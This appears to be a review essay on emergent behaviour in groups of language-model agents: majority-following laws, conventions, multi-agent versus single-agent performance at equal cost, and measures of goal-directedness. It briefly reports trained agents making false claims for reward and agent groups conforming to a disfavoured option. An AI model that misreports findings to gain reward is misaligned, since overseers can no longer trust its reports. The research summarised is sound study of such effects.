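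### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

Even a real disagreement in a model's reasoning may not affect its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined where markers such as "wait" and "but" open a sentence in the reasoning traces of three models, before and after the point where the model settles on its answer. Both words were among the most frequent markers on either side of that point, and no marker shifted in the same direction in all three models. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "wait" whether the model has already settled on its answer.

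The text of a trace can still help a model reach its answer. Writing out the intermediate step helped the model that Abreu and colleagues tested on invented facts. But it remains uncertain whether a particular objection affects the answer. Steering doesn't settle this, because it alters the network's internal state, which affects both the trace and the answer. A more direct test would be to delete or reverse one objection in the text, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers did something similar with the rhyme and the Sokoban routes when they changed a suspected plan.

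### One network writes every voice

Unlike the visitors at Plymouth, the voices in a trace share parameters and probably blind spots, and the model writes each voice with all the earlier ones in its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related failure called degeneration of thought, in which a model already confident in a wrong direction becomes more so by reflecting on it.

A single network can nevertheless benefit from criticising itself if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Countdown is an extreme case, since a few sums verify a solution that took dozens of attempts to find. The critic doesn't need knowledge or an outlook that the proposer lacks. Kim and colleagues used Countdown for the steering experiment and for the comparison of dialogue with monologue, so their causal evidence comes mostly from a task where self-checking is unusually effective.

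Neither experiment tests whether the voices are usefully independent. Showing that would require evidence that they make different errors, or that together they carry information about the answer that none carries alone. It would also require a reliable way to tell the voices apart. In the human debates, the judge attributed between 69% and 82% of the words to the right speaker, depending on whether there were four, three or two speakers. A trace has no true speakers, so the judge's attributions there can't be checked in the same way.

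Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating one. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* offers three explanations that fit the evidence. Models may have learned that certain patterns of speech help them reason, they may contain internal representations of distinct reasoners, or they may combine hypotheses and strategies in a way that only looks like a conversation when written down. Changing a feature associated with the conversational style, or the format of the starting data, changed how well the models performed, which is evidence that the style is not purely decorative. But a single reasoner that had learned to doubt its first attempt could produce the same results.

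## How agents reach agreement and order without a leader

Agents that run separately influence one another only through what they see of each other, unlike the voices in a reasoning trace. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether this is enough for a group to agree by giving groups of agents a choice with no right answer. The study used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

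Half the agents in a group started out supporting one of two options, and half supported the other. A program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents under random names with the option each supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The program then updated the list and picked again, until everyone agreed or time ran out. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and weren't shown their own current option. The prompt offered no reward and didn't tell the agents to agree. The options were meaningless letters, because models strongly preferred "yes" when the choice was between "yes" and "no". The researchers also swapped the letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

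### The majority force

Let m be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, so a 60/40 split gives m = 0.2. For most models, the chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority.

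A majority grows if agents choose its option more often than its current share. From a 60/40 split, an agent with β = 1.5 chooses the majority option with probability of about 0.65, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8 the probability is about 0.58, so the majority tends to shrink towards an even split. The threshold is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small, and βm is larger than m only if β is above 1.

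A growing majority can stop short of unanimity. With β = 1.5, it stops at about 93%, where as many agents leave it as join it. If all N agents already agree, each picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so a full round of choices produces about Ne^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, the same threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

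The equation also describes a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as most of the others. In the magnet, β is the inverse of the physical temperature, but it has little to do with a language model's temperature setting, which the researchers varied between 0.2 and 1 without much effect.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model they tested obeys this law, but in the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and leaned somewhat against small majorities.

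The law meets the definition of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues use, since a single number predicts what the group will do next. The design makes this easy, though, because agents without memory or lasting names have almost nothing except m to respond to. The experiment also doesn't show why the models follow the majority. A model that tends to repeat the most common item in a list would produce much the same curve as one that responds to social pressure. The most advanced models hardly changed their behaviour across five versions of the prompt, including one about joining a group on a social network, but every version showed agents the others' choices.

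### How large a group can agree

For most models, β fell as the group grew. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list, so difficulty with counting doesn't explain the decline. A group reaches its size limit when β falls to ½ ln N. The time to agree grows logarithmically with N below that limit and exponentially above it, so in practice groups over the limit never agree.

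| Model | Estimated size limit | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested | Above 3.5 |

Groups of 50 Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never fully agreed. In another simulation, the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and, whenever a group failed to agree, split it according to the option each agent chose. Over several rounds, the agents separated into smaller groups that did not split again.

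The newest model version in the study dates from June 2024, so these limits are of little use for predicting what current models would do. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had higher limits, but the study included only a handful of models. The evidence is also limited at the top of the range because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. I would not put much weight on the comparison.

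ScienceAlert points out that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents saw only lists of simple choices. A person who read a list of 1,000 choices could presumably follow the majority too.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces this game and seven other simulations using stand-ins that copy language models' decisions. It argues that what each agent perceives is the deciding factor. In this game, every agent perceives the state of the whole group, a condition that the next two experiments remove.

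### Conventions from meetings of two

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents meet in random pairs. In each meeting, both agents chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five meetings but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner, so they had no reason to aim for a convention that everyone shared.

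Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by about round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a convention, at a similar speed when measured in rounds of the whole population.

The process resembles the ants' choice between two paths. In a version with only two letters, agents used the same letter again 99.4% of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Once a letter becomes slightly more common by chance, agents who use it succeed more often and keep using it, which makes it even more common.

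Chance only partly determined which letter won. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with "A", and the group settled on it. But groups favoured certain letters even when agents showed no significant preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias.

The study's own data suggest a simpler explanation. After two failed meetings in which the letters M and Q came up in one order, agents chose M 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Each agent therefore did have a bias, but it appeared only once the agent had something in its memory. A researcher could have found it without running a group, by giving a single agent an invented history. The group produced those histories and amplified the bias until everyone used the same letter. This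 is still a good reason not to rely on testing agents with an empty memory.

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the formation of norms in such groups to what the models learned in training. They add that an emergent result is credible only if it holds when incidental details of the set-up change. Ashery and colleagues' results held under changes to the prompt, the letters, memory length and group size.

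### Order among neighbours, and why it needs noise

Random pairing lets a convention spread from any agent to any other. In Wang (2026), *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, the agents instead had fixed positions and saw only their immediate neighbours. They had no memory and couldn't send messages.

Wang placed 81 agents on a triangular grid that wraps around at the edges, so each had six neighbours. Every agent took one of three roles, A, B or C, and each neighbour in the same role counted as a conflict. The prompt stated the group's goal, which was for no agent to have any conflicts, but agents could not see whether the group had reached it. A solution exists in which the roles repeat in a regular pattern across the grid.

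A group can fail to find its best arrangement if each agent always makes the choice that causes the fewest immediate conflicts. Suppose that an agent has role C, and that three of its neighbours have role A, two have B and one has C. The agent conflicts with one neighbour if it stays in C, two if it switches to B and three if it switches to A. It therefore stays, as does every other agent in a similar position, and the group is stuck with conflicts that it could have avoided. To escape, some agents have to make choices that are worse in the short term. In physical materials, heat causes random moves of this kind.

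Language models were poor at producing this noise themselves. In a simpler test, Wang told four models to behave like an atom in a magnet at a given temperature, which should sometimes take the less likely of two states. Two of the models worked out the correct probabilities in their reasoning, but all four always gave the more likely state. One reply cited the lack of a random number generator as the reason. Raising the models' temperature setting changed the wording of their answers but not how often they chose a less favorable option.

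Wang then offered the agents an optional die, a tool that picks a role at random using weights the agent chooses. No model left the stuck position described above without the die. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 left it through a weighted roll in 21 of 96 trials. On average, it gave a weight of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to the role with one extra conflict and 0.003 to the role with two. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B did so only four times in nearly 4,700 trials.

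The results on the full grid were as expected from these trials. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents reached zero conflicts after 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and 34 from another. From the first arrangement, groups of the other three models still had between 17 and 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents never rolled the die when they had no conflict, so the noise stopped once the pattern was complete instead of continuing to break it up.

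When asked for a reason, Claude Opus 5.5 answered that a neighbour in the same role faces the same situation, so if both stay, the conflict remains. That argument makes sense for agents that act simultaneously, but Wang's program never updated two neighbours at the same time. The rolls helped because they got agents out of stuck positions. The program's turn-taking also adds a little outside coordination to a system that otherwise has none.

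Added noise isn't always necessary. Wang also put 12 agents on a circular track with three lanes, six travelling in each direction, and let each see only two cells ahead and behind. In five of eight runs, the lanes became one-way, with the direction of each lane varying between runs. Claude Opus 5.5's lanes became one-way without the die, because its answers already varied enough for agents meeting head-on to get past each other. Adding the die made its lanes settle more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra usually repeated its answer when blocked, and its lanes became one-way only in a run with the die.

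These systems are small, with only one run for each condition on the track, and Wang describes the results as observations rather than statistics. Still, they help explain why randomness has opposite effects in different tasks. In De Marzo and colleagues' game, joining the majority always brings the group closer to agreement, so random choices only hinder it. On the grid, the group may have to pass through a worse arrangement to reach a better one, so some randomness can help. Some randomness also helped in Riedl's guessing game, where copies that reasoned alike got stuck.

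### When everyone agrees on the wrong option

A group that agrees can be stuck too. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the majority game with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, on which models do have preferences. The law then needs a second term:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here h is the bias, which is positive if the model prefers the first option. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first option 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second option, however, the agent chooses the first only 8% of the time, so the group stays with the second option. With a stronger bias of h = 0.4, the agent chooses the first option 17% of the time against the same majority. That is more than the 10% who already hold the first option, so its support grows and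 the group eventually returns to it.

A group can get stuck on the option it disfavours if its tendency to follow the majority (β) is strong enough to override its preference for the other option (h). At β = 2, this can happen when h is below about 0.27. At β = 3, it can happen when h is below about 0.43.

The experiments fitted this account well. When groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided over whether to classify people by self-identified gender or biological sex, they always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of the agents started in favour of biological sex, virtually all the groups stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model settled on renewable energy from any starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups of Gemma 3 27B could get stuck, compared with about 60% for the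 Gemini model in the study and 30% for the ChatGPT model. The researchers also started groups on the disfavoured side for 20 random pairs per model, and the theory correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured one.

Under these conditions, a group that moves to the other option while some stubborn agents are present may stay there after they leave. The remaining agents don't remember the earlier influence, but each sees a list of choices that the stubborn agents helped to shape. Ant colonies have a similar problem when they keep using an established trail after a shortcut opens.

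De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with human values doesn't guarantee that a group of them will be aligned. The general point is sound, but in this study "misaligned" means only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that choice is good. One pair of options is pizza and pasta, where neither choice is a failure of alignment, and people disagree about which side is right on many of the political questions. The researchers also measured the bias within the group setting rather than by asking agents for their views in isolation.

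The set-up probably encourages conformity as well. An agent can't see its own previous opinion or anyone's reasons, so it has no argument to defend or assess. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Agents that could discuss the question might resist a bad majority better, or they might persuade each other to join it.

Even so, agreement is a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose that 51 agents each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two options. If they choose independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If they instead choose in turn and follow the majority so far, the first few choices may determine the result, and a unanimous vote then provides little more evidence than those few choices did. Averaging worked at Plymouth because the competitors wrote down their guesses separately.

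The bad option agents settle on might be ordinary. In ScienceAlert's example, agents writing software together might keep choosing an inefficient design because it is already common in the code. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) mentions a more sudden danger, in which trading agents start acting in unison and cause a flash crash.

### A town where higher demand didn't raise wages

A market needs its members to respond to changes, rather than to agree, so that the effects reach people who didn't see the original cause, as in Hayek's tin example. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested this in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, using a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. Its 100 agents worked, shopped and talked to each other, and those who owned businesses could set prices and wages. The simulation tracked every rupee.

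In simulations of two weeks each, business revenue was 4.62 times as high when 12 times as many tourists arrived, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Wages rose by 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale in both cases.

Money given directly to agents didn't circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, and almost two weeks later, 96.7% of the resulting difference in wealth remained. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

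Hayek's mechanism works only if someone changes prices, and these agents hardly ever did. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. They were also slow to learn from failure. Over 94% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the simulation limited the number of conversations, yet they kept sending them despite a clear error message.

Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky partly by design, and they haven't separated the effect of the design from that of the agents' behaviour. Two weeks is also a short time for menus and pay rates to change, even in a real town. They compared tourist numbers using only one model, Qwen3.8-27B. With normal tourist numbers, replacing it with another model changed every outcome they measured, so a different model might also have responded differently to demand. More generally, *Mobility, Memory,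 and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that language-model simulations of societies are still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently and show biases.

Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but they didn't test this. If the reminder made wages follow demand, that would mean the agents could already run a responsive market but didn't adjust pay without a prompt.

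## When a group of agents does better than one agent at the same cost

A group of agents can reach agreement without solving problems any better than one of its members would alone. A higher score is also weak evidence that collaboration helps, because a group uses more computation and gets more attempts. If four agents each write 5,000 tokens, the group uses four times as many tokens as one agent and has four chances to find the answer. An equal-budget comparison removes this advantage by giving the group and the single agent the same amount of computation.

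Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a ratio that they call collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the group's performance, and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can achieve with the group's whole budget. If the ratio Γ = Φ_M/Φ_S is above 1, collaboration helped. Φ_S is hard to find because one agent could use a large budget to think for longer, check its work, or make several attempts and take a vote. A researcher who picks a poor strategy for the single agent will overstate Γ.

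### Three baselines

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with three baselines. It expresses the group's cost as n_B = k/c₁, where k is the number of tokens the group writes and c₁ is the average number that one independent agent writes. A group that writes as much as six independent agents therefore has n_B = 6. The group reaches level 1 if it beats a single agent, and level 2 if it also beats a majority vote of n_B independent agents. To reach level 3, it must beat their pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly.

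Suppose that independent attempts are each right with probability 0.6. A majority vote of five attempts is right about 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). A group that costs as much as five agents and scores 68% does no better than a majority vote. If it scores 90%, it may only be good at recognising the best of its members' answers.

Achieving the 99% requires a way to tell which attempt is right. Pass@n is useful as a ceiling, like the one Chen described for methods that choose among several models' answers. A group that exceeds it must have produced right answers through its members' exchanges.

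Real attempts are less varied than the example assumes. If pₓ is the chance of a right answer to question x, then

pass@n = 1 − E[(1 − pₓ)ⁿ]

where E is the average over questions. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has an average of 0.6 too, but five attempts leave both its vote and its pass@5 at 60%.

The budget counts the tokens that agents write but not those they read. This favours groups somewhat, because agents in a debate read a great deal of each other's text.

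### When every agent has the same information

He and colleagues rebuilt three existing methods with copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In one, agents debate. In another, they share a message board, and in the third a coordinator delegates work to the others. None of the methods clearly beat an equal-cost vote on any of six benchmarks where every agent could see the whole question. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, debate scored 17 percentage points below the vote, the coordinator 36 points below and the message board 51 points below. (The rebuilt versions differ from the originals in several ways, so these gaps may not apply to the originals.)

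Larger agents had the same problem. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B debated graduate-level science questions and scored 89.9%, which was not a confirmed improvement over a single agent. At least one agent was right on about 95% of the questions in a group of independent agents with the same total cost. In one record, a confident majority outvoted the only member with the right answer.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C the full text of a problem and M the messages that agents write after reading C. The data processing inequality states that

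I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

Here I is mutual information, so an agent that reads only the messages cannot learn more about the answer than one that reads the original. In tests with three model families on questions that require a chain of facts, single agents matched or beat teams that used the same number of thinking tokens. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, so Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when it doesn't, or when the teams use more computation.

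### Facts that only one member holds

The inequality favours a single agent only if that agent has all the information. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used "hidden profile" tasks to study groups in which no member has all the information. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows point to a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the members.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to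 West City, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking that truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway. The agents do not know that their information differs.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents could combine facts once somebody mentioned them, but failed to ask what the others might know.

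People have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that human groups discuss shared information much more than information only one member has. On three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to both people and GPT-4.1, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, while GPT-4.1 with all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the model. Li and colleagues selected most of the benchmark's tasks because GPT-4.1 usually failed them without the full facts, so the scores do not indicate how often groups fail in ordinary work.

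What the agents exchange makes a large difference. He and colleagues tested several methods on HiddenBench with four Qwen3.8-27B agents:

| Method | Accuracy | Pass@n at the same cost | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | 36.9% | 70.0% | 2 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% | 2 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 73.2% | 3 |
| All facts shared, with comments | 88.1% | 69.1% | 3 |
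| Each agent forwards only its own facts | 95.9% | 64.9% | 3 |

In the first two methods, agents mostly passed on conclusions they had drawn from part of the evidence, and the agents that read these conclusions adopted them. A persuasive argument in a comment sometimes misled even an agent that already had all the facts it needed. Copying the facts word for word avoided this.

Level 3 is easier to reach here than it sounds, because each independent agent in the comparison had only a quarter of the private facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%, so Γ measured against that agent is only about 1.02. The group pooled information well, but there would be little reason to use a group if somebody could give one agent all the facts.

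Sometimes one agent can't read everything it needs to answer a question. In DocSweep, another test by He and colleagues, each answer depends on facts scattered over several documents, and an agent may take only 12 actions, too few to open them all. Three agents divided the documents and a fourth combined their findings. This group scored 93.0%, while pass@n was about 17%. But the researchers included a question only if a single agent with 12 actions usually failed it and a reader that opened every relevant document could answer it. One agent with more actions might therefore have done as well as the group.

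### Training a group on its own output

He and colleagues also tested whether a group could improve by learning from its own work. Each run started with four copies of Qwen3.5-9B. The agents attempted a set of tasks, an automatic check accepted or rejected their outputs, and the researchers trained the model on the accepted ones. The new version replaced the old one only if it did better on tasks that no earlier round had used.

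| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Successful generations | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (planning how to rearrange blocks) | 61.3% | 95.0% | 4 | Not graded |
| HiddenBench (newly generated tasks) | 50.9% | 88.6% | 5 | 2, then 3 |
| Hanabi (a cooperative card game) | 0 out of 25 | About 4.5 out of 25 | 6 | Not graded |

The PlanBench result is weak evidence of collective intelligence, because the agents also improved individually. The share of valid first drafts, which agents wrote before reading each other's work, rose from 37% to 67%. He et al. did not train an agent on its own for comparison. Some of the gain may also come from shorter reasoning, since the share of responses cut off by the length limit fell from 60% to 27%.

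On HiddenBench, the untrained group scored 15 percentage points below pass@n. The first trained generation scored 6 points above pass@n and the fifth scored 23 points above, while the group's cost fell from that of 13.9 independent agents to that of 7.9. Agents working alone never exceeded 18%. The researchers also used these tasks to choose between candidate models, so the group's scores are somewhat optimistic.

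In a separate three-generation run on HiddenBench, four agents trained on their own solo answers under the same limits scored far below the trained group in every generation. This is unsurprising, because an agent that practises alone never receives the other agents' facts. HiddenBench is the only benchmark in the table with this comparison, so single-agent training might do as well as group training on a task like PlanBench, where every agent sees the whole problem.

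A related experiment with the same base model gives better evidence that the group learned to share facts. After one generation of training, an agent with all the facts was no more accurate than before (92.7% and 92.6%). But on tasks that such an agent could solve, a group with the facts divided among its members became 17.7 percentage points more accurate.

Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on one another's hints. The untrained agents lost every game. The first improvement came partly from caution, as the new generation played fewer cards and lost all its lives less often. Further training raised the score to about 4.5 points, compared with 2.9 for a control run that kept learning from the games of one fixed generation. The last two steps are doubtful because the rule for releasing a new model required a gain of only one standard error, which a model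 no better than its predecessor would achieve about 16% of the time.

Whether training helps a group also depends on how the reward is divided. In another test, four small agents searched software documentation for planted contradictions. Before training, 33% of the contradictions they reported were real. Training that rewarded each agent for its own success reduced this to 12%. Giving every agent the team's score reduced it to 15%, since an agent that made only false claims got the same reward as the others. He and colleagues then used Shapley credit, a method from game theory that splits the credit for a finding among the agents that reported it and penalizes each agent for its own false claims. This raised the figure to 58%, although the group still found fewer than one in ten of the contradictions.

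### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models, the newest from late 2025. In centralised teams, a coordinator divides the task among the other agents and checks their results. In decentralised teams, the agents discuss the task and reach a consensus.

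| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, command-line work, a single agent scored 34.4% and a centralised team 27.8%.

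Teams did well when the work divided into parts. In financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while another reads the news and a third studies operations. Crafting in Minecraft, however, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team had separate agents look up the recipe and check the inventory, even though each task took no time, and it used up its budget on messages.

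The budgets may not have been equal. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe them as matched, at about 4,800 tokens per trial, but also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If teams did use more, the extra computation could explain part of their gain in financial analysis. The Minecraft results would also count more strongly against teams, which did badly despite the larger budget. The study also has no majority-vote baseline. It includes "independent" teams, whose members never communicate, but it only joins their answers together.

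Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but in office work, decentralised teams did better than a single agent that scored 62.9%. The threshold comes from a statistical interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score. That interaction is not significant once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. The single agent's score itself remains significant, but this only means that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

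The paper also reports that errors are "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, but these figures measure extra work in the agents' records rather than wrong answers. By the paper's other measure, the ratio of failure rates, teams failed at most about 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Communication grows quickly with team size. The number of turns rose roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so by extrapolation a team of six would need about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents in application development. But total token use kept rising, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't mean that the extra agents improved the result.

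### How much depends on the coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues' results give little reason to credit the coordinator with most of the gains. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on three of the five tasks in the table, and the difference in financial analysis was small. Even independent teams scored 57% higher than a single agent on that task, compared with 81% higher for centralised teams. In a smaller experiment on web research, centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with weak workers and a strong coordinator.

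Agents sometimes create a centre themselves. He et al. let each agent on HiddenBench read only one message, but allowed it to give that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs with Qwen3.8-27B, one agent collected enough rights to read every fact and became a hub. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. Only one of the five other models formed hubs, and it did so in 4.5% of runs. A hub has all the facts but doesn't assign actions to the others, so it is not a central planner in the full sense. The rules encouraged hubs, because only an agent with every fact could post an analysis.

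The self-organised groups cost as much as 21 independent agents, and in the variants the researchers audited, about two thirds of the tokens went on waiting and negotiating. When the researchers appointed the hub, accuracy rose to 86.3% and the cost fell to that of 11 agents. The group with an appointed hub finished 13 percentage points above pass@n, while the self-organised group finished 12 points below it. Of that 25-point difference, 19 points came from better answers and 7 from the lower cost, because a group that costs less is compared with fewer independent attempts (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

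Dividing the work in advance mattered even more on DocSweep. Groups that organised themselves scored 20.0%, because their members opened overlapping documents. Groups scored 86.1% when the model first wrote instructions for how its copies should share the reading. No agent had to give orders during the task, but the plan was in the prompt when the agents began.

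## When a system acts as if it had a goal that no part plans for

The DocSweep agents did best when their prompts contained a plan for dividing up the reading, so it is clear where their goal came from. Other systems keep reaching an outcome that no prompt mentions and no member aims for. By a simple standard, behaviour is goal-like if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Even a marble in a bowl meets this standard, because it rolls to the bottom wherever you release it and rolls back if you push it away. Researchers and philosophers have therefore proposed stricter standards.

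### From useful description to internal cause

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard is the most lenient of the three in common use. On his view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*). For example, someone playing against a chess program can often predict its next move by working out which move would help it win, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

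A stricter standard requires the goal to predict the behaviour better than rival accounts do. The marble fails because gravity already predicts its whole path. The mud-building wasp also fails. It built a second funnel on top of the damaged one, which a list of stimuli and responses predicts and the goal of a finished funnel does not.

The strictest standard for saying that a system has a goal requires an internal state that represents the goal and causes the system's actions. The Sokoban network met this standard for its routes, because its moves changed when researchers changed the plan they had read from its internal state.

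### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The researcher first guesses a goal and writes it as a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. For a single decision, a system that pursues U should choose option d in situation s with probability

P_β(d|s) = exp(βU(d,s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′,s))

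where the sum runs over all the options. This is the temperature rule for tokens again, with utility in place of a token's score and β in place of 1/T, so a larger β means a more consistent pursuit of the goal. MEG measures how much better than chance the best-fitting version predicts the actual choices:

MEG = max_β E[log P_β(d|s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options and E is the average over what the system does. For a series of decisions, we add the terms.

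In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is about 0.69, which predicts the 80% exactly and gives an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

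MacDermott and colleagues also ran small experiments in a grid world with a cliff, a wind and a goal square. Scores fell towards zero as they made the player's moves more random. Scores also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the player still played perfectly, because success is weaker evidence that the player was aiming at anything when many strategies succeed.

The baseline in MEG is random choice, so a high score doesn't show that a goal explains the behaviour better than other explanations do. A mouse that turns towards the stronger smell also scores 0.69. Telling the two explanations apart would require moving the smell away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system was running, and suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

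The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the utility function can be complicated enough, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path is consistent with all three. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one trying to reach it. In their view, a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

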